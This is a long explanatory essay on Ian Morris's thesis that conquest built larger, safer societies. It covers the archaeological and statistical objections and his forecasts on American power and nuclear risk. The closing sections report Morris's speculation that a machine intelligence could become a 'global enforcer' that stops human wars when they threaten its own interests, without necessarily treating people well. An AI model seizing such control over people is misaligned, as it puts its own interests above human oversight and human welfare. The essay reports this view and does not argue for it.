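# Ian Morris's "productive war" thesis and AI-driven shifts in power

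## The claim that conquest made societies safer, 2010 to 2014

Ian Morris is a British archaeologist and historian who teaches classics at Stanford University and writes about history over spans of ten thousand years or more. He argues that conquest built large states, which over centuries made their inhabitants safer and richer. He calls war with this long-run effect "productive" and war that breaks up large states, and so raises violence, "counterproductive". He first published the argument in a journal article, *The Evolution of War* (2012), and then in a book, *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014). He later extended it to nuclear weapons, the decline of American power and advanced AI.

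The thesis grew out of a book on a different question. In *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), Morris asked why Europeans, rather than the Chinese, colonised much of the world, and answered that the reason was geography. To compare the two ends of Eurasia, he built a social development index, which scores a society's ability to get things done by combining energy use, organisation, war-making capacity and information technology. In a 2022 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin and Harris's *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, he recalled how that book led to the next one. His wife read a draft chapter and remarked that there was "a lot of killing in this story". Morris reread it, decided he had the amount of violence about right, and concluded that he would have to explain it.

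Morris also kept the earlier book's reasoning. He argues that geography shapes what societies do, but what they do then changes what their geography means. The Atlantic was a barrier until Europeans had ships that could cross it, and then it became a route. He likens this to biological evolution, in which animals unknowingly alter the environment that selects them. In his account of war, people likewise fight for their own immediate ends and produce larger, calmer societies as a by-product.

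### From farming to government

After the last ice age, the plants and animals that people could domesticate were most plentiful in what Morris calls the "lucky latitudes", roughly 20 to 35 degrees north in the Old World and 15 degrees south to 20 degrees north in the Americas. Farming fed many more people on the same land and crowded them together. Foragers who lost a fight could usually move away, but defeated farmers had no empty land to go to, and leaving meant abandoning cleared fields, terraces and irrigation works. Robert Carneiro named this condition circumscription in a 1970 paper, and the sociologist Michael Mann later renamed it caging. Because the losers stayed, the winners absorbed them into a bigger society.

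Morris finds support for this step in the order that states appeared. Southwest Asia had fully domesticated crops and animals by about 7500 BC and the first cities and central governments by about 3500 BC. South and East Asia reached both stages later, and Mesoamerica and the Andes later still, with states generally appearing three to four thousand years after domestication. This sequence fits caging well, but it fits just as well with a theory that food surpluses built the first states and war was incidental, so the case for war has to depend on the later steps.

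Size alone does not make a society safer, so Morris draws on Thomas Hobbes to explain what does. Hobbes, an English philosopher, argued in 1651 that people live in fear of one another unless a government, which he called Leviathan, is strong enough to deter them all from violence. To explain why a conqueror would provide such a government, Morris borrows from the economist Mancur Olson. In Olson's account, an ordinary bandit roves, taking everything he can carry and leaving with no concern for the ruin behind him. A ruler is a "stationary bandit" who stays and plans to rob the same people again next year, so he has an interest in their having something to take.

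Morris sets out this ruler's purely self-interested calculation in the book's first chapter, which Macmillan published online as *The Wasteland?*. Whatever a rival bandit steals is lost to the ruler's tax collectors, so the ruler gains by spending money to keep rivals out. A murdered subject pays no tax and cannot serve in the army, and fields burned in a village feud produce no grain, so the ruler also gains by suppressing killing inside the territory. Roads and harbours are worth building if they bring in more than they cost.

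The ruler then has to make private violence unprofitable by threatening to punish it. In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Morris paraphrases the ruler as telling subjects to plough their fields and pay their taxes, and warning that if they burn down a neighbour's farm, he will come with far more force than they can muster. Once people believe the threat, the ruler seldom has to send soldiers. Subjects find other ways to settle quarrels, merchants can travel, and trade and living standards rise. Morris describes the dependence of markets on force by saying that the invisible hand "needed an invisible fist", a phrase that David Labaree, a historian of education at Stanford, quotes in an overview of Morris's book *War! What Is It Good For?*

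Morris argues that ancient arms races left governments stronger, even though the military advantage could vanish within a generation. Otherwise, competition between states could have cancelled out the gains from conquest. If one side builds walls and the other learns siegecraft, both have spent a great deal and neither is ahead. Some biologists call this the Red Queen effect: foxes evolve to run faster, rabbits do the same, and neither gains on the other. Morris lists a series of these races in Eurasia: fortification, bronze weapons, disciplined command, chariots, and finally massed infantry with iron arms. To adopt any of these, a society needed a government able to tax, supply and discipline more people than before. Governments that could do so also pacified their own populations in order to fight outsiders better.

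Morris also has to explain why people did not simply agree to merge. Hobbes had allowed for both a "commonwealth by institution", which people create by agreement, and a "commonwealth by acquisition", which a conqueror imposes. Morris holds that in practice the two always go together and that force comes first. He tests this against apparent exceptions. Dozens of Greek cities surrendered much of their sovereignty to Athens in 477 BC, but they did so because they feared Persia, and when several changed their minds in the 440s Athens held them by force. King Attalus III of Pergamum left his kingdom to Rome in his will in 133 BC, when a pretender was stirring revolt and four neighbouring kings were waiting to divide it. Morris's reading of each case is plausible, but a rule that covers "war or the fear of war" is much easier to satisfy than one that covers only war, because almost all rulers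 before modern times had something to fear from their neighbours.

### Rome, from conquest to peace

Morris builds his Roman chapter around two views of the empire. The historian Tacitus has Calgacus, a Caledonian chief about to lose a battle to the Romans in AD 83, say that they make a wasteland and call it peace. More than a century earlier, the orator Cicero had defended the empire in a letter to his brother, then governor of a Greek province. He wrote that without Roman rule the province would suffer every kind of foreign and civil war, and that it ought to be glad to buy lasting peace with its taxes.

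Morris agrees with Calgacus about the conquest itself. Nobody kept count, but he thinks Rome's wars of expansion may have killed more than five million people and led to the enslavement of even more. Ancient authors wrote that Julius Caesar's campaigns in Gaul killed a million of its three million men of fighting age, and that another million were sold as slaves. Victory did not make the Romans safe either. The wars brought in so much plunder that Roman aristocrats fought each other over it, and civil wars repeatedly wrecked the republic between the 80s and the 30s BC.

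Peace came once Octavian had defeated all his rivals. He became the first emperor, under the name Augustus, and took control of the army, and noblemen who had settled scores with private troops turned to less violent methods. Morris's best illustration of how far the change reached is a riot at Pompeii in AD 59, when a gladiatorial show ended in a sword fight between the townspeople and visitors from nearby Nuceria. The town had no police force in the modern sense, but everybody knew the emperor had thirty legions, so the Nucerians complained to him instead of coming back for revenge. Officials investigated, and Pompeii lost the right to hold such shows for ten years.

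Taxation then made the empire richer. By the first century AD about 350,000 soldiers were stationed mostly in frontier provinces too poor to feed them. The government taxed the richer Mediterranean provinces and spent the money on food for the soldiers. Merchants shipped the food to the frontier, and their profits gave the government more to tax. The roads and harbours Rome built for its troops also carried goods. By the estimates Morris prefers, consumption per head typically rose about 50 per cent in the first two centuries after a region joined the empire. The rich gained most, but house sizes, the remains of feasts and the height of skeletons suggest that ordinary people gained too.

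Edward Gibbon, the eighteenth-century historian of Rome, credited the empire's happiness to a run of good emperors. If he was right, Rome's wars do not explain that happiness. Morris answers that Tiberius, Caligula, Nero and Domitian, four emperors whom ancient writers despised, ruled for fifty-six years of the first century AD, and that peace and prosperity probably advanced faster in that century than ever before. This is a good argument against explaining Roman peace by its rulers' character. It shows that the system could survive bad rulers, but it does not by itself show that only conquest could have produced that system.

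The weakest part of the Roman case is the comparison with what came before. Roman writers had strong reasons to call the people they conquered savage, so Morris turns to Greek writers who were hostile to Rome but still described a world of pirates and failing cities. He also cites the hillfort at Danebury in southern England, where attackers burned the gates twice and somebody threw about a hundred bodies into pits around 100 BC. This evidence makes it hard to believe that Europe was peaceful before Rome, but it doesn't give a rate of violent death. Morris calls his own figure for the ancient empires a guess, though he puts it well below his estimate for the Stone Age.

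### Why the steppe cavalry came

The book argues that war was broadly productive in the lucky latitudes from the first farmers to the great empires of Rome, China and India. War was then counterproductive there from about AD 1 to 1415, until European expansion made it productive again from 1415 to 1914. Another chapter covers the wars from 1914 to the 1980s.

The most original part of Morris's theory is his explanation of the turn after AD 1, which he traces to the empires' own success. At the start of the first millennium, Rome and Han China each ruled more than fifty million people. The steppes to their north, dry grassland stretching from Manchuria to Hungary, had for thousands of years been little more than an obstacle to the spread of farming states. That changed when the empires grew rich enough to be worth raiding and herders bred horses big enough to carry armed men for hours. Trade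 and disease now moved across the steppes, and horsemen based there could strike a frontier and disappear. Plagues hit both empires from the 160s onward. The Han state broke up in 220, and Rome collapsed between the fifth and seventh centuries under the pressure of migrations.

Morris names two problems that no empire of the period could solve. Steppe alliances shifted too quickly for any farming state to dominate them for more than a few generations. Defending a distant frontier also took large cavalry forces, and rulers had to keep these strong enough to hold the border but too weak to seize the throne. As rulers lost revenue and command, they handed recruitment to noblemen, who raised their own followers in return for land and plunder. Caging also failed to hold the nomads, because defeated horsemen could ride away.

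The result was a cycle of conquest and collapse that lasted some twelve hundred years. Charlemagne, the Arab caliphs, the Guptas in India and the Tang in China all built large states by conquest, but those states later broke up. Armies shrank, in western Eurasia sometimes to a tenth of their former size, and wars between states killed fewer people than Rome's had. Yet Morris believes that a person's chance of dying violently went up, because the governments that had restrained other kinds of violence were gone. On his account, people can be safer under a strong state that fights big wars than under a weak one that fights small wars.

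Peter Turchin, a founder of the mathematical study of history who had suggested that Morris write the 2012 article, interprets the horsemen's role differently. In *Unproductive War II* he argues that they forced farming societies to organise on a larger scale and so drove the growth of empires in the first millennium BC. He also says that Chinese society kept growing in the supposedly unproductive centuries, from peaks of 50 to 60 million people under earlier dynasties to 120 million under the Song. The two accounts partly agree, since Turchin's growth in territory comes mostly before AD 1 and he too finds that the largest empires stayed about the same size for two thousand years. But Turchin sees the productive force as competition that eliminates societies whose members cannot cooperate, which can happen even while empires are falling. Morris considers whether people end up in bigger and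 safer states, and by that standard the medieval record is poor.

### Guns, ships and the twentieth century

Two inventions ended the cycle. Guns let farming states fight off cavalry, and ocean-going ships let them conquer new places. Both developed mainly in China, but western Europeans, packed together at the end of a continent and unable to escape one another, improved them fastest. Within Europe, this competition led to bloody deadlock because every state acquired the new weapons at about the same time, but overseas it led to empires. Ships in effect extended the cage to the whole planet, because people who lost to Europeans could no longer get out of reach. By the end, European empires and emigrants had taken control of at least half of the world's land and people.

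Morris calls this both the most productive war in history and the setting for some of its worst injustices, including the conquest of the Americas and the abuses in the Congo in the late nineteenth century. It also changed what winning meant. Britain ruled India directly, but drew more of its power from trade across seas that its navy kept open. Morris calls a dominant power that deters other states from fighting in this way a "globocop", a role the United States took over after 1945.

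Morris is less consistent about the twentieth century. His Five Hundred Years' War runs from 1492 to 1991 in the article *The Evolution of War*, including both world wars and the Cold War, but ends in 1914 in the book. According to the journal's abstract, productive war began to turn counterproductive in the twentieth century. In the body of the article, Morris writes that the world wars killed more than a hundred million people but also broke Europe's old deadlock and left two larger powers in charge. He consistently argues that by the 1980s nuclear weapons had made conquest of the old kind unworkable, because a war to unite the world under one government would have left almost nobody to govern.

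### Truman's Law and the price

Morris uses a joke to explain how a single war can be a disaster and still belong to a productive age. A journalist asks President Harry Truman to define a truly great president, and Truman says it is one who is right 51 per cent of the time. Morris told Wiblin and Harris that he came to think of the pattern in wars as "Truman's Law". In a productive period, slightly more wars lead towards larger and stronger governments than away from them, and in a counterproductive period slightly fewer do. The First World War taken alone was counterproductive by any reasonable standard, but Morris sees it differently as the opening of a struggle from 1914 to 1989 in which an American-led order replaced a British-led one.

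The 51 per cent figure comes from the joke, not from a count of wars. In practice, the rule means that nobody can use the thesis to judge a war while it is being fought, or to defend starting one. It also protects the thesis from most counterexamples. A war that destroys a state and leaves chaos is evidence against Morris only if such wars predominate over centuries. He partly chooses where those centuries begin and end, as the shifting dates of the Five Hundred Years' War show.

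In *War, What Is It Good For? These Four Things, Actually* (2014), an adaptation of the book's introduction, Morris calls war "mass murder" and "the worst imaginable way" to create larger, more peaceful societies, but argues that people have found almost no other. Conquerors loot and enslave, he writes, and the defeated may stay poor for generations; the gains come decades or centuries later, to the descendants of both sides. People killed in the Roman conquest of Gaul did not benefit from the peace that followed. Governments also differ widely in what they do for their subjects, and some of the strongest have starved and shot them in enormous numbers. Morris told Wiblin and Harris that fewer violent deaths are a good thing but not the only one, and that people may decide they are unwilling to accept what it takes to achieve them.

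## Objections to the evidence and the causal story since 2014

Morris's claim that people became safer depends on four estimates of the share of people who die by violence, which he set out in *The Evolution of War*.

| Period and place | Rate of violent death | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stone Age societies | 10–20% | Skeletons and modern foragers |
| Roman, Han and Mauryan empires | 2–5% | Morris's guess |
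| Eurasia's lucky latitudes, AD 200–1400 | 5–10% | Morris's guess |
| The world, twentieth century | 1–2% | Death tolls divided by lives lived |

Morris acknowledges that no reliable statistics survive for the two middle periods. He reasoned that the ancient empires must have been safer than the Stone Age and more dangerous than the twentieth century, which put them between 2 and 10 per cent, and he guessed that the figure was near the lower end. This estimate assumes that violence fell, so it cannot be evidence that it did. The military historian Martin van Creveld (2014), in *What War is Good For*, also doubts the claim that violence had returned to Roman levels by about 1700. He calls the figures too uncertain and complains that readers cannot check some of Morris's data because the book gives notes only for quotations.

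Morris calculates his twentieth-century figure by dividing 100 to 200 million deaths from wars, genocides and government-caused famines by the roughly ten billion people who lived at some time in the century, which gives 1 to 2 per cent. He does not list ordinary murders. A bigger problem is that about six billion of those people were still alive in 2000. Dividing the toll by the roughly four billion who had died gives 2.5 to 5 per cent. The two methods would agree if the world's population had stayed the same size, but it nearly quadrupled. By the second method, the century was about as dangerous as Morris's ancient empires, though still about three quarters safer than his Stone Age.

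Morris's yearly figure for 2012 implies a higher lifetime risk of violent death than he reports. The book gives a risk of one violent death for every 4,375 people that year, or 0.023 per cent, and Morris puts average life expectancy at 67 years. If the risk of 2012 held for a whole life, the chance of dying violently would be about 67 ÷ 4,375, or 1.5 per cent. But the article puts the recent rate at "well under 1 percent", and the book's introduction says that people are now roughly twenty times less likely to die violently than in the Stone Age, which implies 0.5 to 1 per cent. At 1.5 per cent, people are only seven to thirteen times less likely to die violently than in the Stone Age, and 2012 looks no safer than the twentieth century as a whole.

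### Counting from bones and from living foragers

Archaeologists estimate prehistoric violence by dividing the number of skeletons with injuries probably caused by another person by the number preserved well enough to examine. They rely mostly on injuries to the top of the skull, because falls usually cause injuries lower down. The result is the share of people wounded by others, including many who survived. McCool and colleagues (2022), in *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence*, gathered 34 samples from seven regions of the world. Most of their sources gave no separate rate for unhealed wounds, so they had to count healed and unhealed injuries together. They also could not tell a fight within a village from an attack by another village.

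Estimates of violence depend heavily on whether they count all injuries or only fatal ones. Fibiger and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe*, compiled data on 2,363 Neolithic skeletons from stateless farming communities. On average across six regions, 10.9 per cent had skull injuries, but only 3.2 per cent had fatal ones. The figure for all skull injuries would fit Morris's Stone Age range, while the figure for fatal ones is a third of the range's lower limit.

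The true share of violent deaths was certainly above 3.2 per cent, because many ways of killing leave no mark on bone, but nobody knows how far above. Archaeologists also miss injuries that do mark bone. In *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues (2021) used microscopes to examine 61 skeletons from Jebel Sahaba, an ancient cemetery in the Nile valley. They found over a hundred injuries that nobody had recorded since the excavation in the 1960s.

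Morris knows about these problems. He told Wiblin and Harris that the rule is to compare like with like, for example by counting only clearly fatal skull wounds in every period. Killings that go undetected then distort the comparison less, provided they make up a similar share in each period. Some archaeologists instead pool large, mixed samples and trust that the errors cancel out. He called this a "rather wild assumption" that has nonetheless worked in other fields.

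The other source is people who lived without a government until recently. Anthropologists ask them how their relatives died and work out what share were killed. The share can be very high, as in the Inuit groups Turchin cites, where murder accounted for 30 per cent of adult men's deaths. Critics answer that the societies studied this way are few and small, and that most had already had dealings with states and traders. The dispute was fiercest over the Yanomamö of the Amazon, whose violence Napoleon Chagnon recorded for many years. Prospect's *Book review* (2014) recounts that opponents even accused him of causing the violence by handing out machetes. Reason's *Blood and Leviathan* rejects much of Morris's book but says the evidence does support a very violent Stone Age.

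*Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE* (Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak, 2023) comes closer to testing Morris's sequence, because its sample spans the rise of the first states. The sample includes 3,539 people aged fifteen or over from seven countries between Turkey and Iran, and the skeletons of 323 of them, or 9.1 per cent, have skull injuries or weapon wounds. Violence was low among Neolithic villagers. It peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BC, when the first cities and rudimentary states appeared, then fell until about 1500 BC and rose again.

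The long fall after 3300 BC is good evidence for Morris's Leviathan. It came as Mesopotamian kingdoms acquired courts, officials and the means to police their subjects, and it continued even though those kingdoms fought one another. After allowing for region, battle sites, royal tombs and towns, the rate in the last part of this period was roughly a sixth of the peak. (Baten and colleagues describe this as a drop of about 6 per cent, apparently misreading a logarithmic coefficient.)

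The earliest part of the series fits Morris's thesis poorly. Neolithic villagers, who had no state, suffered violence at about a quarter of the peak rate, and less than people under the early Bronze Age states. Baten and colleagues had expected this, because Neolithic groups had room to avoid one another. Crowding may therefore have increased violence before governments reduced it, in which case the first states were partly solving a problem that farming had created. Violence rose again in the centuries when Assyria was building its empire by conquest, although drought and the collapse of older states may explain part of that increase.

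The skeletons come from one region, with two thirds from Turkey and only 65 from the Late Bronze Age, and the series stops before Rome. But *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years* provides similar evidence about crowding from the Central Andes, using records of 7,983 adults from 116 sites or groups of sites. Its main finding is that a stable climate and low population pressure predict peace, and neither is a measure of a state's size or strength.

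### Whether a short peace can show a trend

Better counts would still leave a statistical problem. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb argued in 2016 that a few enormous wars account for most war deaths, so an average taken from the historical record can badly understate the danger. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued that the decades since 1945 are too short to show that war is in decline. He also found no sustained fall in how likely wars are to become very large once they begin.

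If wars on the scale of the two world wars break out at random, once a century on average, the chance of seeing none in the 69 years between 1945 and the publication of Morris's book is e^−0.69, or about 50 per cent. A peace of that length would therefore be unsurprising even if the risk of such wars had not fallen.

Morris's own example shows how much one event can change the total. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Morris thinks a nuclear war that night could have killed a billion people. By his method, the twentieth century's rate of violent death would then have been 11 or 12 per cent instead of 1 or 2, just above the bottom of his Stone Age range.

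A defender of Morris can reply that his case doesn't depend mainly on the years since 1945. Much of it concerns feuds, raids and murders, which are small and numerous, so their average rates are far more stable than those of large wars. Homicide in Europe fell over several centuries that included the Thirty Years' War and both world wars, so a lucky gap between big wars cannot explain the decline. This is a sound defence of the claim that governments pacify their own subjects, but a weaker one of the claim that the overall rate of violent death has fallen, because a single very large war could kill as many people as centuries of falling homicide had saved.

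### Whether war did the work

The reviewer in Reason objects that if Morris calls a war productive only because it left a larger and safer society behind, then productive wars make societies safer by definition, and some other factor must decide which wars turn out well. He thinks Morris finds that factor in the steppe horsemen, and argues that the geography is wrong. Europe faced no major nomad invasion between the Magyars' defeat at the Lechfeld in 955 and the arrival of the Mongols in 1240. On that theory, empires should have grown there in that period, but Germany and Italy became more fragmented. Central power also crumbled in Japan after the fourteenth century, though events on the steppe barely affected the country.

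Morris can avoid circularity because historians can judge whether the losers of a war were caged, meaning they had nowhere to go, without knowing how the war turned out. That makes "wars between caged peoples build larger states" a testable claim, but it seems to be false of western Europe, where caged states with the same new weapons fought to a deadlock. So caging is not enough by itself, and one side also needs an advantage that its rivals cannot quickly copy.

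The same reviewer explains the medieval stall differently. He argues that until about 1720, growing populations kept reaching the limits of their resources, and societies then broke down whether or not horsemen attacked them. Sustained innovation ended this pattern, and in his view Europe innovated because it was divided and its rulers had to compete. If conquest had been the source of growth, he reasons, Europe would have done even better under a single Habsburg or Bourbon ruler, and China should have outpaced Europe. This is a serious objection to Morris's claim that war made people richer. It is a weaker objection to his claim that war made them safer, because the competing rulers also fought one another for centuries.

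Turchin accepts more of the theory. In *A Productive Way of War* he called Morris "fundamentally right" that war built large societies. But he argues that steppe horsemen drove the growth of empires, and cites three jumps in the size of the largest empires as support. These followed the chariot, then cavalry, and after 1500 cannon and ocean-going ships. The first two jumps are hard to credit to horses alone, however. By Morris's chronology, Assyria began using massed iron-armed infantry and cavalry together around 900 BC, so the growth in empires that followed fits both explanations.

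Their other disagreement is about whether the killing matters. Turchin notes that villages in New Guinea fought constantly without ever producing a large state, and that the United States and the Soviet Union beat Germany largely by making more tanks and aircraft. He thinks the productive force is competition between societies, which need not, in principle, be violent. In a later post, he imagines aliens stopping all wars between states. Unless some peaceful form of competition replaced war, he expects that elites would enrich themselves, cooperation would decay, and people would eventually return to fighting in small bands.

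The historian Jeremy Black objected to Morris's "habit of using concurrence to demonstrate cause" in his 2014 review of the book for *Times Higher Education*. The Middle Eastern skeletons illustrate his point. Violence fell while kingdoms were centralising, but in the same centuries written law and formal courts spread and long-distance trade reached its peak. Baten and colleagues say they cannot draw causal conclusions from this. Conquest may have made the rest possible, as Morris holds, or trade may have paid for the courts.

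One objection is that trade or voluntary union might have reduced violence without conquest. The reviewer in Reason points to long-lasting networks of small states, such as those of Southeast Asia from the seventh to the fifteenth century, but concedes that nobody knows how violent they were. Baten and colleagues mention a better case, the Pueblo farmers of the American South-West. Research there links a decline in violence to confederacies between villages, and a rise to the expansion of aggressive neighbours. A possible modern example is the European Union, which Turchin describes as voluntary, though he thinks the Cold War had a lot to do with its beginnings. Morris includes the effects of fearing war among the effects of war, so he could claim the European case as support for his thesis, and the Pueblo case too if the villages joined together for defence.

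### Governments that kill, and the people they conquered

The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise China rapidly, caused a famine between 1959 and 1961. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to more than 45 million. China then had about 650 million people, so between 2 and 7 per cent of the population died in three years. Morris thinks roughly the same share of people in the ancient empires died violently over a whole lifetime.

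The Great Leap Forward famine does not overturn the long decline in violence that Morris describes. Even 45 million deaths are less than half of one per cent of the ten billion lives in his twentieth-century calculation, which already includes famines that governments caused. The famine is a stronger objection to his explanation for the decline. In that explanation, a "stationary bandit" keeps his subjects alive because he needs their taxes and labour, but Mao's government was strong, secure and at peace with its neighbours when it took grain from starving peasants. Morris grants that dictatorships are far more likely than democracies to do this. If the kind of government matters this much, though, a government's strength alone does not explain safety, and conquest does not guarantee the better kind.

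Counting famine also raises the question of what else to count. Prospect observes that the European empires killed millions of people and that the diseases they carried killed millions more. Including twentieth-century famine but not the epidemics that followed conquest makes the more recent period look worse by comparison. Including both gives a much higher death rate for the centuries of European expansion, which Morris regards as the most productive.

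Another objection is that no death rate, however low, can make up for what the losers of these wars suffered. Calgacus, the Caledonian chief, was speaking for people about to be killed or enslaved. A reviewer of the book in the Daily Beast (2014) calls the thought that their descendants may live in safety "a weak consolation" to them. The reviewer adds that conquest destroys whole societies and their cultures, a loss that nobody can include in the calculation, and says that Morris largely avoids the question. Turchin thinks that war built today's large societies, but he still calls it evil, to be accepted only to prevent something worse.

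The conquest of the Americas is the hardest case for Morris's thesis. He accepts that violent death there in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries was far more common than in most of the European empires. He also writes that by 1913 barely 1 per cent of people in western Europe and its settler colonies could expect to die violently. But most people in those colonies were settlers or their descendants, so the low rate is little evidence of how the displaced nations fared, and an average can improve because the victims are no longer there to be counted. The case also fits his theory poorly. A ruler who absorbs a defeated people gains by keeping them alive to pay taxes, but settlers who wanted land could gain by driving its owners away or killing them.

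## Morris's forecasts about American power and machine intelligence, 2010 to 2023

Morris began forecasting almost by accident in the last chapter of *Why the West Rules—For Now*, where he projected his social development index forward to see when Eastern societies would catch up with Western ones. If both scores kept growing as they had in the twentieth century, they would be equal in 2103. He does not take the date very seriously, and jokes that a good prediction should be precise and fall due after its author is dead. He was more surprised that both scores would reach about 5,000 points by then, up from a little over 900 for the West when he wrote.

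### From 900 points to 5,000

Morris has given two different ratios of this rise to all the growth since the last ice age. In 2022 he told Wiblin and Harris that the coming century would bring roughly nine times as much growth. In October 2023, in a second interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said four times. The score has risen about 900 points since the ice age, so the ratio is (5,000 − 900) ÷ 900, or about 4.6. Rounding the present score up to 1,000, as Morris did in 2022, gives about 4. "Nine times" appears to be a slip, since it would take the score to at least 9,000.

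In 2023 he also described the projection as linear, but his figures require compound growth. In 2022 he said that a jump of 4,000 points would be five times the change of the last century, which implies a rise of about 800 in the twentieth century. Linear growth would add another 800 this century, bringing the score only to about 1,800. To reach 5,000, the score would have to increase fivefold, as it did in the twentieth century, when it rose from roughly 200 to 1,000.

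Morris has some reason to expect this, because on his figures growth has sped up over thousands of years. But the same record includes long periods in which development fell. Rob Wiblin, who hosted both interviews, pointed out that economists typically think technology improved faster between 1920 and 1970 than it has since. Morris answered that these economists are looking mainly at rich countries whose industrial economies have matured, and that the effects of computing have yet to show up in growth.

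Morris expects the rise to 5,000 points to change what it means to be human. He thinks that simply multiplying everything, so that the largest cities hold 140 million people, misses this. An ice-age forager could understand the claim that output would grow thirtyfold, but not that farms, villages and kings would first have to replace the forager's whole way of life.

### Why he rules out a middle path

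Morris takes two futures seriously, which he calls "singularity" and "nightfall". Futurists use "singularity" for the point when technology advances so fast that change is almost instantaneous. "Nightfall" is the title of an Isaac Asimov story about a planet whose people periodically burn down their civilisation. Morris dismisses a third future in which people live much as they do now, with better gadgets.

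His main reason is that the world cannot stay as it is. Keeping its present way of life would require replacing fossil fuels and cleaning up the air and oceans, and he thinks technology powerful enough to do that would change everything else as well. If invention stopped instead, today's emissions and nuclear weapons would remain, and he expects that this would end in collapse.

Morris thinks a collapse would now be harder to recover from. The fall of Rome did not affect China, and North America escaped the destruction of the Second World War and helped the rest of the world rebuild. Today's societies are so closely connected that he describes them as a single global experiment, with nobody outside it to start again.

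This is a good argument against a world that stops inventing, but a weaker one against a world that improves slowly. Solar power could replace coal without changing what it means to be human. Nuclear weapons make collapse likely only if the yearly chance of a nuclear war is high enough. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century, while 0.1 per cent a year adds up to less than 10 per cent. Morris offers no yearly figure. Publishers Weekly made a related complaint about his 2014 book, that he swings between doom and sunny predictions and leaves little room for anything in between.

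In *The Evolution of War*, Morris had described a calmer possibility, in which the growth curve flattens once a single government rules the planet. His alternative was again a catastrophic collapse.

### The weakening globocop

No world government is in prospect, and Morris sees the United States as the nearest substitute. He titled the last chapter of *War! What Is It Good For?* "The Last Best Hope of Earth: American Empire, 1989–?". He argues that from 1815 to 1914, when Britain was the "globocop", any government that went to war without British approval took a huge risk, and that American power has had the same effect since 1945.

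Nuclear weapons made the consequences of a major war much worse still. Morris told Wiblin and Harris that they had become "existential", and gave the example that if an Iranian leader destroyed Israel with a nuclear weapon, Iran might be wiped out in return. But the weapons did not end conflict. Soviet and American leaders learned to keep their disputes below the level at which either side might use them, though they nearly misjudged that level over Cuba in 1962 and again in 1983. Others, such as al-Qaeda in 2001, looked for methods that fell short of war between states.

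Morris credits both nuclear weapons and American power with keeping the peace. Because the two arrived together in 1945, the record since then cannot show how much each contributed. If nuclear weapons were the main reason for the peace, a weaker United States matters less than he thinks.

In his 2014 book, Morris predicted that the United States would lose its power to act as globocop, because he thought it was losing the economic lead on which the role depended. He saw no replacement. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The upside of war* (2014), he wrote that the next forty years "promise to become the most dangerous in history". He thought a third world war was more likely to start with a local nuclear war in the Middle East that drew in other powers, as a local crisis did in 1914, than with a surprise attack in space or on computer networks. He advised the United States to stay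 out of wars that did not affect its vital interests.

Morris's model for the danger is Germany after 1890. In his account, German leaders came to think that Britain could no longer assemble a coalition against them, or that they could face one down if it did. He told 80,000 Hours that Vladimir Putin had made a similar calculation in the past decade, and that many scholars of international relations think the Chinese leadership is doing the same.

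Morris compares each confrontation with the United States to a throw of dice in which 27 sixes would once have meant the end of the world, and 24 are now enough. If the number of dice thrown equals the number of sixes needed, disaster has become 216 times more likely, but its odds are still only about one in five quintillion per throw. The comparison therefore shows that the risk has risen, but not by how much. In 2022 Morris still thought that leaders generally know how far they can go without causing disaster, and that a major nuclear war was unlikely in the near future.

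Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits the forecast, but it is weak evidence for the explanation. The United States had never promised to fight for Ukraine, so Putin could expect no American army there even if he did not believe that American power was fading. Critics also doubt that the globocop keeps the peace at all. *War Is Good for Us, Dumb New Book Claims*, a polemical review by the anti-war campaign World BEYOND War, objects that the United States brought death and disorder to Afghanistan.

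Morris worries more about nuclear proliferation than about the old rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. He argues that the Cold War was dangerous but fairly stable because only two powers mattered and each knew roughly what the other would do. The number of warheads has fallen by about 90 per cent since the 1980s, a trend he calls the happiest graph on Earth, but governments have begun to build new ones.

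Nuclear weapons also weaken the method behind Morris's forecasts. He told the journalist Parry (2013) that it is hard to find individuals who changed the big story through their decisions before the twentieth century. In 2022 he named John F. Kennedy, during the Cuban missile crisis, as the first person able to change the balance of development between one end of the world and the other. "Truman's Law" averages over many wars, so it is little reassurance if a single war could end the series.

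### A race against a new enforcer

By 2023 Morris was describing the coming decades as a race between the growing danger of war among states with ever more powerful weapons and the arrival of what he called "a wholly new kind of global enforcer", a machine intelligence strong enough to stop people from fighting. If human institutions can prevent a catastrophic war until then, he thinks such wars will become less likely, because the machines will not allow them if they are against the machines' interests.

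The forty dangerous years in Morris's 2014 book end in about 2054, but he recalled that while writing it he expected machine intentions to matter more than human ones at some point in the next century, which could be decades later. Automated weapons may arrive well before any enforcer. In The American Scholar's *Once and Future Warfare*, Morris noted that many experts expected wealthy countries to have fully robotic weapons by the 2040s. He doubts that treaties could prevent this, because aircraft that decide in nanoseconds would defeat those that wait for a human pilot.

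Morris's idea of who would enforce peace has changed since 2014. The Philadelphia Inquirer's review describes his hope that people with chemically, genetically or electronically altered brains would replace the Pax Americana with a "Pax Technologica". Stanford News' *Humanity is turning into a 'different kind of animal,' Stanford historian says* (2015) reported his view that technology might produce "post-humans" as far from us as we are from Neanderthals, and in both accounts the new powers descend from people.

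By 2023 Morris doubted that humans and machines would merge. He objected to the word "artificial" because a conscious machine would regard itself simply as a different intelligence, and he thought it might not want to share its existence with people. Wiblin agreed and compared a merger to building an aircraft by attaching birds to it. The change matters for the theory because altered humans might keep some human loyalties, but a separate machine intelligence would need its own reason to protect people. It would have an interest in preventing a nuclear war, which could destroy the power stations and factories it depended on. That interest would lead it to stop people from fighting one another, but would not by itself lead it to treat them well.

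### The exchange with Wiblin

In the 2023 interview, Wiblin asked Morris whether advanced AI might bring back the conditions of most of history, when people grew rich by commanding more violence than their neighbours. Today, Wiblin said, Bill Gates does not raise a private army and the United States does not seize Canada's oil sands, because both do better by trading.

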